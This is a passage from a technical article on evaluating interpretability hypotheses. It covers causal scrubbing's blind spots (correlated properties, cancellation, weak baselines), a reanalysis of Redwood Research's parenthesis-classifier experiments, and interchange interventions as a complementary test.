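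A score can also mislead when researchers use it only to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size made by editing known ones. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes reproduced less of the model's behaviour on new inputs, even when both evaluations used the same type of replacement.

### Properties that usually occur together

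Suppose a part of the network tracks property A, but the hypothesis is that it tracks property B. Both properties are yes-or-no, and they disagree on a fraction q of the inputs. The two inputs in a matched swap have the same value of B, so the swap can only hurt the network's performance if they differ in A.

If A and B agree on the reference input and also on the donor, the two inputs have the same value of A, and the swap is harmless. A harmful swap therefore needs at least one of them to be an input on which A and B disagree. The reference input is one of these with probability q. The donor is too, because a lemma in Redwood Research's appendix shows that each input the algorithm draws follows the dataset's own distribution. The probability that at least one of two things happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so

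P(harmful swap) ≤ q + q = 2q

If properties A and B disagree on 1% of inputs, at most 2% of the swaps at that node are harmful. If each harmful swap raises the loss by 2, the average loss rises by at most 0.04. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing will not flag such a mistake when the properties are highly correlated, and calls this a common way for a hypothesis to be partially correct. Redwood found an example in its parenthesis classifier, involving two versions of a test that counts parentheses.

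When q = 0, no swap is harmful, so we can't distinguish the two claims, however many runs we do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that the data don't determine which explanation is right, and argues that it underlies many failures in the field. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the data instead of an arbitrary one. In causal scrubbing, this would mean naming other plausible properties that sort the dataset into the same groups.

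When q is small but not zero, the rise in loss is roughly proportional to q, so the number of runs needed to detect it grows as 1/q². *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a similar result for measuring the causal effects of two correlated features. The number of samples needed to distinguish them grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is their correlation. For two evenly divided yes-or-no properties, 1 − ρ equals 2q, so this bound also grows as 1/q². The problem in that paper disappears if the experimenter can set one feature independently of the other.

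Two rare properties have a small q even if they are only loosely related, because they agree on every input that has neither. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a lighthouse, one in a thousand has a semicolon in its first line, and half of the lighthouse texts also have the semicolon. The two properties then disagree on 0.1% of texts. If a node tracks the semicolon but the hypothesis is that it tracks the lighthouse, only about 0.15% of the swaps are harmful.

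The correlation between these properties is only about 0.5. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, identified concepts about as well at that level of correlation as at lower ones. Most swaps in the example are harmless because few texts have either property. Even if we hypothesized that the node is unimportant, so that any text could be a donor, only about 0.2% of swaps would be harmful.

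The test becomes much more sensitive if the researcher draws reference inputs from the texts on which the properties disagree. For example, under the hypothesis, a text that has the semicolon but doesn't mention a lighthouse can swap with any other text without a lighthouse. There are plenty of these donors, and almost none have the semicolon, so nearly every swap is harmful. But to choose such reference inputs, the researcher must already suspect that the node tracks semicolons.

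### When gains cancel losses

More runs don't help if the swaps improve the model's performance on some inputs as much as they harm it on others. In the formula for the average, d(v) can be negative, so the sum can be zero even when the hypothesis is false. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this "cancellation" and gives two artificial examples.

In the first example, each input is a pair of bits, and the four possible pairs are equally common. The correct answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The model always returns the first bit, while the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The algorithm may therefore swap any two inputs with the same second bit:

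| Input | Correct answer | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The swaps raise the error on two inputs and lower it on the other two, so the average stays at 0.50. With 10,000 resamples, the researchers measured 0.51 and attributed the difference to sampling noise. They count this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the percentage is undefined. The model does no better than random labels, which also give 0.50, so the formula divides by zero.

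The second example avoids this problem. The inputs are lists of numbers whose last element is −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the correct answer is their sum. The model adds up the whole list and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter, so the test replaces it at random. Half the time the value doesn't change, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases, −1 replaces 1, which cancels the model's mistake and makes the error 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error is 4. The average is still 2.0, compared with 6.0 for random labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

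Improvements on some inputs can cancel damage on others only if the model makes mistakes, since swaps can't improve a perfect score. If the loss can't be negative, these improvements can lower the average loss by at most its original value. Redwood Research's parenthesis classifier has a loss of only 0.0003, so improvements could hide very little damage. Language models have much more room to improve, and a small improvement on common inputs can offset damage to a rare group. If the loss rises by 2 on one input in a thousand, an improvement of about 0.002 on each of the others would cancel it.

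A small group of inputs can also improve the average score. Redwood Research describes a game in which a model is asked for a bit that it can't work out. A correct guess scores 2 in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, while a wrong guess scores −1 in easy mode and −20 in hard mode. Saying "I don't know" scores 0 in either mode. The best strategy is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, which scores 0.25 on average if the modes are equally common. A false hypothesis might be that the model guesses in easy mode but gives the correct answer in hard mode.

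For a hard input whose answer is 1, the algorithm must then pick another input on which the hypothesis gives 1. Half the time, it picks an easy input on which the model happens to guess 1, which is the correct answer for the hard input. The swaps therefore raise the average score from 0.25 to 2.625. If only 5% of the inputs were hard, the swaps would still add about 0.45, which could hide a lot of damage elsewhere.

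Redwood Research also gives two ways this could happen in real networks. First, a network may have components that suppress a rule of thumb on inputs where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, these components only interfere with it, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can make the rule look more useful than it is. Second, swaps can reduce noise. If two parts of a network make errors in the same direction, drawing their activations from different inputs lets some of those errors average out.

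### Looking at individual inputs

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss recovered on individual inputs instead of the average. In the example with the sums, this would show that half the runs changed the error by 2. Researchers at Redwood Research told the authors that they had started doing the same.

When runs are noisy, a researcher can search for the damaged inputs in two stages. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs suffer damage of 2, and the spread for each input is again 1.8. Four runs per input give a standard error of 0.9. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, about 60 of the damaged inputs will show a rise of more than two standard errors, but so will about 2,300 of the others. The researcher can then run only these inputs another 25 times each, enough to separate most of the real cases from the false alarms. The whole search takes about 460,000 runs, a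 seventh of the number needed to detect the rise in the average, and it also identifies the inputs responsible.

A reader of the post suggested a simpler change, averaging the absolute difference between the original and scrubbed loss on each input. For the sums, this gives 1.0 instead of zero. Improvements on some inputs can no longer cancel increases in loss on others, but an increase of 2 on one input in a thousand still adds only 0.002 to the average.

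Redwood Research prefers to compare average losses because part of a model's behaviour may be noise, and a stricter comparison would require the hypothesis to explain that noise too. For example, a randomly initialised model gives particular outputs for no interesting reason. One reader objected that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may matter a great deal on another. This objection is persuasive for rare properties, because a mechanism that handles unusual cases will look like noise on a dataset with few of them. The better comparison depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model's average performance on this dataset or predict its behaviour on other data.

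### An adversary who chooses the swaps

Shlegeris suggested another way to deal with cancellation, which is to choose the permitted swaps that do the most damage. If the hypothesis is exactly right, even these swaps should do no damage. Shlegeris thought this was equivalent to having an adversary add distinctions to the hypothesis and then drawing swaps at random as before. Another commenter pointed out that an adversary choosing the swaps directly could also use a single donor for every input in a group, which no added distinction can achieve.

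Working through the two cancellation examples shows that these versions catch different errors:

| How the swaps are chosen | Loss in the XOR example | Loss in the sum example |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| At random, as in causal scrubbing | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| At random, after an adversary adds distinctions | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| An adversary picks one donor per group | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| An adversary picks a donor for each run | 1.00 | 3.0 |

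In the XOR example, added distinctions can prevent the swaps between 01 and 11, which improve performance, while still allowing the harmful ones between 00 and 10. They don't help with the sums, where the error is always 2 plus the new last element minus the old one. By Redwood Research's lemma, the new element has the same distribution as the old one however finely the adversary divides the inputs, so the average error stays at 2. With one donor per group, the adversary can detect the problem with the sums by always replacing the last element with 1. But this method misses the XOR problem, since any constant answer is right for one of the two inputs in each group and wrong for the other. Only an adversary who chooses separately for each run can detect both problems.

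This last version is also the hardest to interpret when a hypothesis is only approximately right, because the adversary will exploit any harmless variation between donors. If the loss is normally distributed across donors with a standard deviation of 1.8, the worst of two donors will look about 1.0 worse than average, and the worst of a thousand about 5.8 worse. Common properties then look worse than rare ones because they have more donors. Giving the adversary the same number of donors for each input would make the comparison fairer. In the discussion of the post, its authors noted that a worst-case score probably gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

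The adversary has to choose the reference inputs as well as the donors. If it picks the worst donor for each reference input but the researcher averages over the dataset, damage to a rare group is still weighted by the group's frequency. An adversary that chooses both will report the full damage of 2.

Redwood Research considers its adversarial scheme unfinished. The adversary may want to redraw the model's graph in a way that can't be combined with the original hypothesis, and the researchers don't know how to handle this. They also suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

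Even an ideal adversary can only use inputs in the dataset, and it has no choice to make when an input can only be swapped with itself. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the romantic sentences because their dataset included kisses and necklaces. They think the circuit may well do very poorly on objects outside the dataset's list of eight, but their search could not have found such failures, however many pairs it tried.

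## The parenthesis classifier: a test on an unbalanced dataset

The most detailed public example of causal scrubbing is still from 2022, when Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research tested an explanation of how a small model classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Few random strings are balanced, so they added extra balanced ones to their dataset. They report some results separately for balanced and unbalanced strings, so readers can work out how much the added strings affected the scores.

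A string is balanced if every opening parenthesis has a closing partner later in the string and no closing parenthesis is left over, as in "(()())". The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It has three layers with two attention heads each. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and in this model they can do so in both directions. The model takes a start marker followed by up to 40 parentheses as input and outputs its answer at the marker's position.

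Larger language models also have to balance parentheses, for example when they write code. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied why models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters still make mistakes at this. Many attention heads and neurons make predictions independently, and errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. The 2022 model is far simpler and almost never wrong, so explaining it completely looked feasible.

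### Why a quarter of the strings are balanced

About 92% of the training data consisted of random strings with an even number of parentheses. The rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and tricky strings that other models had misclassified. The hypothesis and experiments cover only the random strings, on which the model has an accuracy of 99.99% and a loss of 0.0003. Chan and colleagues left out the tricky strings mainly for convenience, since the model performs poorly on them and good performance is easier to explain.

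Balanced strings make up about 26% of this random data because the researchers raised their share. If each parenthesis were a fair coin flip, there would be 2⁴⁰ equally likely strings of length 40, or about 1.1 trillion. The number of balanced ones is the 20th Catalan number, 6,564,120,420, so their share is

6,564,120,420 / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Shorter strings are balanced more often (about 4% are at length 10), but balanced strings are still a small minority. If only 0.6% of the strings were balanced, a model could reach 99.4% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". A test would also reveal little about balanced strings. Each experiment consists of 2,000 scrubbed runs, with inputs drawn from 100,000 strings. About 520 of those runs have a balanced reference input when 26% of the strings are balanced, but only about 12 would at 0.6%.

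### The count test and the horizon test

A simple way to check a string is to read it from right to left, adding one for each closing parenthesis and subtracting one for each opening parenthesis. The string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- the count test, which requires the total to end at zero;
- the horizon test, which requires the total never to fall below zero along the way.

The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test, because the total is −1 after the first step. The string "()))" does the opposite.

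The hypothesis is that the model computes, at each position, what fraction of the parentheses from there to the end of the string are opening ones, rather than keeping a running total. A string passes the count test if this fraction is exactly 0.5 at the first parenthesis, and it passes the horizon test if the fraction is at most 0.5 at every position.

Chan and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. They proposed that head 0.0 computes the proportions and that the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, turn them into yes-or-no results. In their account, heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the count test's result to the start marker, while head 2.1 checks that the horizon test passed at every position.

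They already had evidence that this hypothesis was incomplete. When they measured how the outputs of heads 2.0 and 2.1 affected the answer, head 2.0 pushed it towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that failed only the horizon test. It shouldn't have done so if it only carried the count result. This may be because head 1.1, which has no role in the hypothesis, detects some horizon failures and passes that information to head 2.0.

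### Two versions of the count test

The first experiment (1a) tests only the last step, in which the three heads deliver their results to the start marker. Besides the reference input, each run uses four strings:

- one for head 1.0 and another for head 2.0, both with the same count result as the reference input;
- one for head 2.1, with the same horizon result as the reference input;
- one random string for everything else that feeds directly into the answer.

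The scrubbed model had a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 88% of the loss recovered. Its average loss was 1.31 on balanced strings but only 0.25 on unbalanced ones, so it was strongly biased towards predicting "unbalanced".

In the second experiment (1b), the researchers changed the property for heads 1.0 and 2.0 so that a string had to pass the count test *and* start with an opening parenthesis. This start-and-count test rules out strings such as ")(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but can't be balanced. These strings can no longer serve as donors for the two heads when the reference input is balanced, but they now can when it fails the new test.

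The loss fell to 0.30, a recovery of 93%. It fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced ones. This is good evidence that the heads respond to the first parenthesis as well as to the count. However, Chan and colleagues point out that the 88% figure alone would not have shown that anything was missing, because the two properties are highly correlated. To find such errors, they suggest comparing two experiments that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed, then checking which donors raised the loss.

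### The same results with few balanced strings

Each class counts towards the average loss in proportion to its share of the dataset. The last column of this table recalculates the averages for a 0.6% share of balanced strings, keeping the losses on each class fixed:

| Property for heads 1.0 and 2.0 | Loss on balanced strings | Loss on unbalanced strings | Average at 26% (published) | Average at 0.6% |
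|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count test (1a) | 1.31 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Start-and-count test (1b) | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Difference | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

When the share of balanced strings in the dataset falls from 26% to 0.6%, the difference between the hypotheses shrinks from 0.22 to 0.07. Balanced strings account for about three quarters of the difference at 26%, but only about 5% at 0.6%. The improvement on balanced strings is just as large, but they are now so rare that it has almost no effect on the average.

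A difference of 0.07 would also be harder to distinguish from chance. The published standard errors of the two losses are 0.04 and 0.03, so the standard error of their difference is about 0.05. The measured difference is more than four times that, while 0.07 would be only about one and a half times that, although the standard errors would probably also be somewhat smaller with fewer balanced strings.

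Reweighting the results is not the same as repeating the experiment on natural data, because the dataset also supplies the donors. Suppose all the strings have length 40 and come from fair coin flips, with balanced strings then added until they make up 26%. Among the strings that pass the start-and-count test, 86% are balanced. Among those that pass the horizon test, 75% are. A balanced reference input therefore usually receives activations from other balanced strings. The probability that this happens at all three heads is

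0.86 × 0.86 × 0.75 ≈ 55%

In these runs, the heads should all push the output towards the right answer even if their labels in the hypothesis are wrong. Without the added strings, only 10% of the possible donors for heads 1.0 and 2.0 would be balanced, and 5% of those for head 2.1. All three donors would be balanced in about one run in 2,300.

Adding balanced strings therefore gives them more weight in the average loss, but also makes the test easier for them. On natural data, heads 1.0 and 2.0 would mostly receive activations from strings that pass the heads' test but fail the horizon test. Head 2.0 often pushes towards "unbalanced" on such strings, so the loss on balanced strings would probably be well above 0.65. This would barely change the average, because even a loss of 5 on every balanced string would add only 0.03 if those strings made up 0.6% of the dataset.

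Reporting the loss on each class separately solves the weighting problem, because readers can calculate the average for any class balance they consider realistic. It is a coarser version of the check on individual inputs that *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends. It doesn't show how the losses would change with different donors, so researchers also have to repeat the test with other donors, or at least report which ones it used.

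### Forty separate draws for one head

The next experiments test hypotheses about earlier parts of the network. Experiment 2a specifies where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information, and recovers 88% of the loss. Experiment 3a specifies how head 2.1 performs the horizon test. Under this hypothesis, the head's input at each position only has to carry the horizon result for that position, so the algorithm can draw a different string for every position, up to 40 in all, as long as each string has the right result at its position.

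The loss rose to 0.97 (77% recovered), and on balanced strings it was 3.61. Chan and colleagues explain that head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position, so one false alarm can change the answer to "unbalanced". False alarms occur because the activation at a position carries more than the result of the horizon test there. A donor may pass the test at that position but fail it nearer the start of the string, and the activation can contain some evidence of that failure.

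With many draws, even a small rate of false alarms does a lot of damage. If each draw had an independent 2% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one in 40 draws would be

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

The untouched model doesn't have this problem on a balanced string, because the activations at all 40 positions come from that string, which has no failures.

False alarms only hurt when the reference input is balanced. When it is unbalanced, they push the model towards the right answer. The published averages imply a loss of about 0.04 on unbalanced strings, down from 0.18 in experiment 1b:

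(0.97 − 0.26 × 3.61) / 0.74 ≈ 0.04

Rounding makes this figure uncertain, but it should be below about 0.1.

At a share of 0.6%, the average for the position-by-position hypothesis would then be about 0.06, lower than the 0.18 for experiment 1b and the 0.26 for experiment 1a, so the ranking would reverse. The position-by-position hypothesis would have the best average even though, under it, the scrubbed model misclassifies roughly half of all balanced strings. It would also appear to improve on experiment 1b, although it is a more specific version of the same hypothesis and permits more swaps. A researcher who saw only the averages could easily conclude that they confirmed the added detail.

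### An improvement that didn't appear

Chan and colleagues traced part of the problem in experiment 3a to head 0.0. They had assumed that it gives equal attention to the current position and everything after it, and none to what comes before. In fact, it also gives some attention to earlier positions. They therefore replaced the proportion in the horizon test with an adjusted one:

adjusted proportion = b × share of opening parentheses before the position + (1 − b) × share from the position onwards

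Here b is the attention that goes to the earlier part of the string. Adjusting for it changes the result of the horizon test on some strings, but never changes whether a string passes both tests. If a string passes the count test, half of its parentheses are opening ones, so the share of opening parentheses can't be above 0.5 in both parts. The later part gets more weight per parenthesis than the earlier part, so for these strings the adjusted proportion exceeds 0.5 exactly when the share in the later part does.

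With the adjusted test, the position-by-position hypothesis recovered 84% of the loss instead of 77%, and the improvement came from balanced strings. The researchers expected the adjusted test to help in experiment 1b too. If a string has many more closing than opening parentheses but ends in an opening one, it fails the original horizon test at its last position. Head 2.1 often doesn't clearly signal this failure, because most of head 0.0's attention at that position goes to the earlier closing parentheses. The model still classifies the string correctly because head 2.0 detects the unequal count.

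Such a string is a bad donor for a reference input that passes the start-and-count test but fails the horizon test. For that input, head 2.1 is the only one of the three heads whose output should indicate a problem, and the activation it receives from the donor doesn't clearly indicate one. The adjusted test counts such strings as passing, so they can no longer be donors for a reference input that fails.

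The loss should therefore have fallen, but it rose from 0.30 to 0.33, which was not a significant change. In a footnote, Chan and colleagues suggest that the loss didn't fall because few strings in the dataset pass the start-and-count test but fail the horizon test.

Their explanation is plausible. Under the same coin-flip assumptions as before, these strings make up about 4.2% of the dataset, or 84 of the 2,000 reference inputs. If both losses have a standard error of 0.03, the difference between them has one of about 0.042, and a fall in the average would have to be about 0.085 to reach two standard errors. To produce that, the loss on those strings would have to fall by

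0.085 / 0.042 ≈ 2.0

Even a considerable improvement could therefore go unnoticed, but the result is equally compatible with no improvement. Running the two versions only on reference inputs of this kind would help settle the question, and the 100,000 strings should include thousands of them.

### Worse than a constant guess

The full hypothesis (experiment 4) combines the accounts of all three heads and includes a formula for predicting part of head 0.0's output. The scrubbed loss was 1.22, about the sum of the losses when the researchers tested the two halves separately (0.53 and 0.68). The full hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss.

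A model that ignores its input does better. If it always gives "balanced" a probability of 26%, its loss is

−0.26 × ln 0.26 − 0.74 × ln 0.74 ≈ 0.573

This constant guess recovers about 87% on the scale Chan and colleagues use. The last column below sets the zero point at the constant guess's loss instead of the shuffled loss. The accuracy listed for the constant guess is that of always answering "unbalanced".

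| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered | Loss recovered, with the constant guess as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |
| Count test (1a) | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| Start-and-count test (1b) | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| 1b, with the sources of the count result (2a) | 0.55 | 87% | 88% | 4% |
| 1b, with the horizon test by position (3a) | 0.97 | 85% | 77% | −69% |
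| 3a, with the adjusted proportion (3b) | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Full hypothesis (4) | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |

The researchers scrubbed nine hypotheses. Four had a lower loss than the constant guess, but only experiment 1b's loss was clearly lower. For the other three, the difference was less than 1.5 standard errors.

The original percentages look high because shuffling is a weak baseline for such a confident model. Shuffling pairs about 38% of outputs (2 × 0.26 × 0.74) with an answer from the other class, and the loss on these mismatches averages about 11.2, which brings the shuffled loss to 4.30. With a baseline loss this high, even large errors lower the score only a little. A control experiment replaced head 0.0's output on the paths to heads 1.0 and 2.0 with its output on a random string. This removed the information those two heads supposedly use for the count, but the score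 fell only from 88% to 84%.

The shuffled loss also depends on how common balanced strings are. If only 0.6% of strings were balanced, mismatches would occur in about 1.2% of cases, and the shuffled loss would be about 0.13. If their losses on each class stayed the same, the hypotheses in experiments 1a and 1b would then recover about −90% and −40%, instead of 88% and 93%.

One of the researchers made the comparison with a constant guess in a comment after publication and apologised for leaving it out, but still defended the full explanation as meaningful. Scrubbing preserves much of the variation in the model's activations, so the scrubbed model can remain very confident even when it is wrong, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The researcher expected that fitting a simple correction to the scrubbed model's confidence would make the model perform much better than a constant guess.

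The published accuracy supports at least part of this defence. Suppose we keep the answers that the scrubbed model gives under the full hypothesis, but assign each of them a probability of 82%, which is how often they are right. The loss is then

−0.82 × ln 0.82 − 0.18 × ln 0.18 ≈ 0.47

This is better than 0.573, so the scrubbed model retains information about whether a string is balanced. The gain is modest, at 18% of the way from the constant guess to a perfect score. A correction that also used differences in confidence between strings might produce a larger gain.

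Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the research, replied to the comment. Lin didn't object to using evaluations in which a model can do worse than a constant guess, but thought the researchers shouldn't expect anyone else to care about such scores without very extensive justification, including adversarial tests. Shlegeris later credited Lin and others with raising doubts about the scores, in the discussion of Redwood Research's main post.

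Two of the team's experiments show why adversarial tests matter here. The input to head 2.1 at each position is a sum of outputs from earlier components. In experiment 3c, the researchers made the position-by-position hypothesis more specific by claiming that only the outputs of the first attention layer and the first two feed-forward layers matter. The algorithm could then draw each of these three outputs from a different string with the right horizon result, and take the rest of the sum from a random string.

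This should have made the test harder, but the score rose from 77% to 84% because mixing outputs from several strings removed some of the false alarms. In experiment 3d, where the three outputs came from one string and the rest of the sum from another, the score was 81%.

Chan and colleagues don't accept either gain as legitimate. Both hypotheses also permit the algorithm to take the whole sum from a single string, so an adversary could require this. The test would then be the same as in experiment 3a, and the score would fall back to 77%.

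## Interventions that are expected to change the output

Every swap in causal scrubbing should leave the model's performance unchanged. A reader of Redwood Research's post quoted its limitation about properties that no other input shares, and asked whether researchers could also make swaps that should change the model's behaviour and check that it does. Such swaps would avoid the shortage of donors, because an input with a rare property differs from nearly every other input in the dataset.

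A team member replied that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could take the model off distribution. The test might then fail even if the hypothesis correctly explained how the model works on ordinary inputs.

### How serious the objection is

Suppose a model records in two places that a text is in French, and its later layers depend on the two records agreeing. Copying an activation from an English text into one place creates a conflict that no ordinary text causes, and the model may respond unpredictably. A matched swap, from another French text, would keep the records in agreement.

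Causal scrubbing also creates unusual mixtures of activations, but it keeps the ordinary joint distribution of the property values that feed into each node. A swap that changes one value can break that distribution, depending on the dataset. In Redwood Research's toy model, activation A represents whether the first number is above 3, and B represents whether the second is. If the dataset contains all four combinations, changing A's value while keeping B's produces a combination that the model often handles. If the two numbers were always on the same side of 3, the same change would produce a combination that the model had never processed.

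New combinations of features are hard to avoid when a property is rare. If only one input has the property, it appears with only one set of other features, so moving it to another input nearly always creates a new combination. The objection is therefore most serious for rare properties, which most need this kind of test.

However, this is mainly a reason to distrust failures. A success is good evidence if the hypothesis predicted a particular new output, but weak evidence if it predicted only that the output would change, because almost any damage to a network changes its output. Even a correct specific prediction is not conclusive. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, warn that swapping part of an activation can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the property.

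### Interchange interventions step by step

An interchange intervention tests a specific prediction about how the output will change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) defines it as an operation on both the network and the hypothesis. Each runs on a base input, with some of its internal values replaced by those it would have on a source input. The experimenter then compares the network's output with the hypothesis's.

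In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) study a network that adds three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that an activation represents P = X + Y and that the network adds Z later. Suppose the base input is (2, 3, 4) and the source input is (6, 1, 9).

1. Calculate P on the source input: 6 + 1 = 7.
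2. Give P this value in the hypothesis while keeping Z from the base input. The predicted output is 7 + 4 = 11.
3. Run the network on the source input and record the activation.
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activation with the recorded one.
5. Count a success if the network outputs 11.

The network would normally output 9 for the base input and 16 for the source input, so an output of 11 is hard to explain unless the activation carries X + Y. Other outputs would suggest other explanations. The table is based on the assumption that any information the activation doesn't carry comes from the base input.

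| What the activation carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |
| X | 13 |
| Y | 7 |
| Z | 14 |
| X + Y | 11 |
| X + Z | 18 |
| Y + Z | 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 16 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions in which the network's output matches the prediction. This task has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the activation carries only X, the output matches whenever both inputs have the same Y, which gives a score of 10%. If the activation has no effect, the output matches whenever both inputs have the same P, which gives a score of 6.7%.

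Pîslar and her co-authors trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to do this task perfectly. They then searched each layer for P using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions in the activations to swap to produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. Up to layer 4, the network represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added all of them. In between, X + Y scored higher than the other two partial sums, but none of the three was fully accurate.

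The hypothesis that P is the complete sum X + Y + Z got a perfect score at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it doesn't specify the order of the additions. To get this score, the swapped directions only need to contain all the information that determines the answer, and 256 directions were enough. A perfect interchange score can therefore be as uninformative as a perfect causal scrubbing score.

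### How this differs from causal scrubbing

A matched swap is an interchange intervention in which the base and source have the same value of the property, so the predicted output is the same as the original. In the addition example, causal scrubbing could use only the 6.7% of pairs with the same P to test that node. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to select inputs. It never intervenes on the hypothesis or compares the hypothesis's output with the network's.

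Causal scrubbing gives every path through the network its own copy of the input. If node B feeds into both C and D, C can receive one version of B's activation while D receives another. An ordinary interchange intervention on B gives both the same version. Causal scrubbing can therefore create mixtures that ordinary interchange interventions can't, and each method may reject hypotheses that the other accepts. A commenter on Redwood Research's post at first described causal scrubbing as a subset of interchange interventions, but later changed this view.

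The hypothesis that a node represents the entire input and that the output depends only on this node passes causal scrubbing, because every swap replaces the node's activation with itself. Under this hypothesis, an interchange intervention on the two inputs in the addition example should produce the source's answer, 16. If the network outputs 11, the hypothesis is wrong.

Interchange intervention accuracy also scores each pair separately, whereas causal scrubbing averages the loss, which lets improvements on some inputs cancel damage on others. But both methods check only the final output, so neither can detect a false claim about a mechanism that doesn't affect that output.

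An interchange intervention takes only a few ordinary runs, so it avoids the exponential running time of causal scrubbing. However, there may be a huge number of interventions to try. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Replacing the result for one pair allows 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and replacing both results from separate sources allows 81³ = 531,441. The researchers had set the network's weights by hand to follow the hypothesis, and it passed every test.

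### What one rare input can do

Suppose one text in a dataset of 1,024 mentions a lighthouse. It has no partner for a matched swap, but it can be the source for interventions on the other 1,023 texts. More generally, let k of the N inputs have the property. They allow k(k − 1) matched swaps with one another, not counting self-swaps, and k(N − k) interventions that copy the property into an input without it:

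| Inputs with the property | Matched swaps among them | Interventions that copy the property elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,044 |
| 10 | 90 | 10,140 |
| 512 | 261,632 | 262,144 |

An equal number of interventions go in the other direction, with the rare input as the base. Some of these tests are uninformative because the property doesn't affect the output for every base input. In Redwood Research's toy model, making the first number exceed 3 doesn't change the output if the second number already exceeds 3.

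The researcher has to select these pairs deliberately. Only 2,046 of the 1,048,576 ordered pairs in the dataset (about 0.2%) combine the lighthouse text with a different text. If the hypothesis failed on all of them and succeeded on every other pair, its accuracy on random pairs would still be 99.8%.

The 1,023 interventions are also far from independent, because they all copy the same activation from the lighthouse text. As with matched swaps, the tests can't distinguish "mentions a lighthouse" from any other feature that only this text has, whichever bases the researcher chooses.

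More bases also can't show whether another lighthouse text would behave the same way. If the results vary between sources with variance σ²(source), and between bases with variance σ²(base), the variance of the average over k sources and m bases is roughly

σ²(source)/k + σ²(base)/m

With only one source, adding more bases does not change the first term. If the hypothesis is right for 80% of all possible lighthouse texts, there is a 20% chance that the only example in the dataset is an exception, and all the tests may then fail.

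Choosing the bases carefully can rule out some alternative explanations. If the lighthouse text is a long poem, the researcher can use other long poems as bases. A change in the output then can't be due to the node carrying the feature "is a long poem", because the base already had that feature. This works for common features, but not for features unique to the source.

### Why researchers curate the pairs

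Researchers often select pairs so that the predicted output differs from the original. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, did this so that they could observe the effect of each intervention. They studied how language models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, even when the labels are arbitrary words. They hypothesized that a model first works out the answer and then translates it into the words the examples use.

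In one experiment, the source prompt used the labels "true" and "false", while the base prompt used "cat" and "dog". When the source's answer was "true", the base's answer was "dog". The activations at the last token were then copied from the source run into the base run. If these activations carried only the answer, the model should translate it into the base prompt's labels and output "cat".

In Gemma-7B, intervening in the first 17 layers mostly left the output as "dog". In layers 18 to 20, at least 70% of the outputs changed as predicted in nearly all settings. In later layers, the model increasingly output "true", which suggests that the activations already held the source's own label. Because the three possible outcomes were different words, the experiment could show where the hypothesis held and how it failed in other layers.

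Without this selection, the accuracy score can be high even if the activation does nothing. Let u be the share of pairs that predict no change. If the model answers every base correctly, an activation with no effect scores u. When the output depends only on a yes-or-no property with frequency p, two random inputs give

u = p² + (1 − p)²

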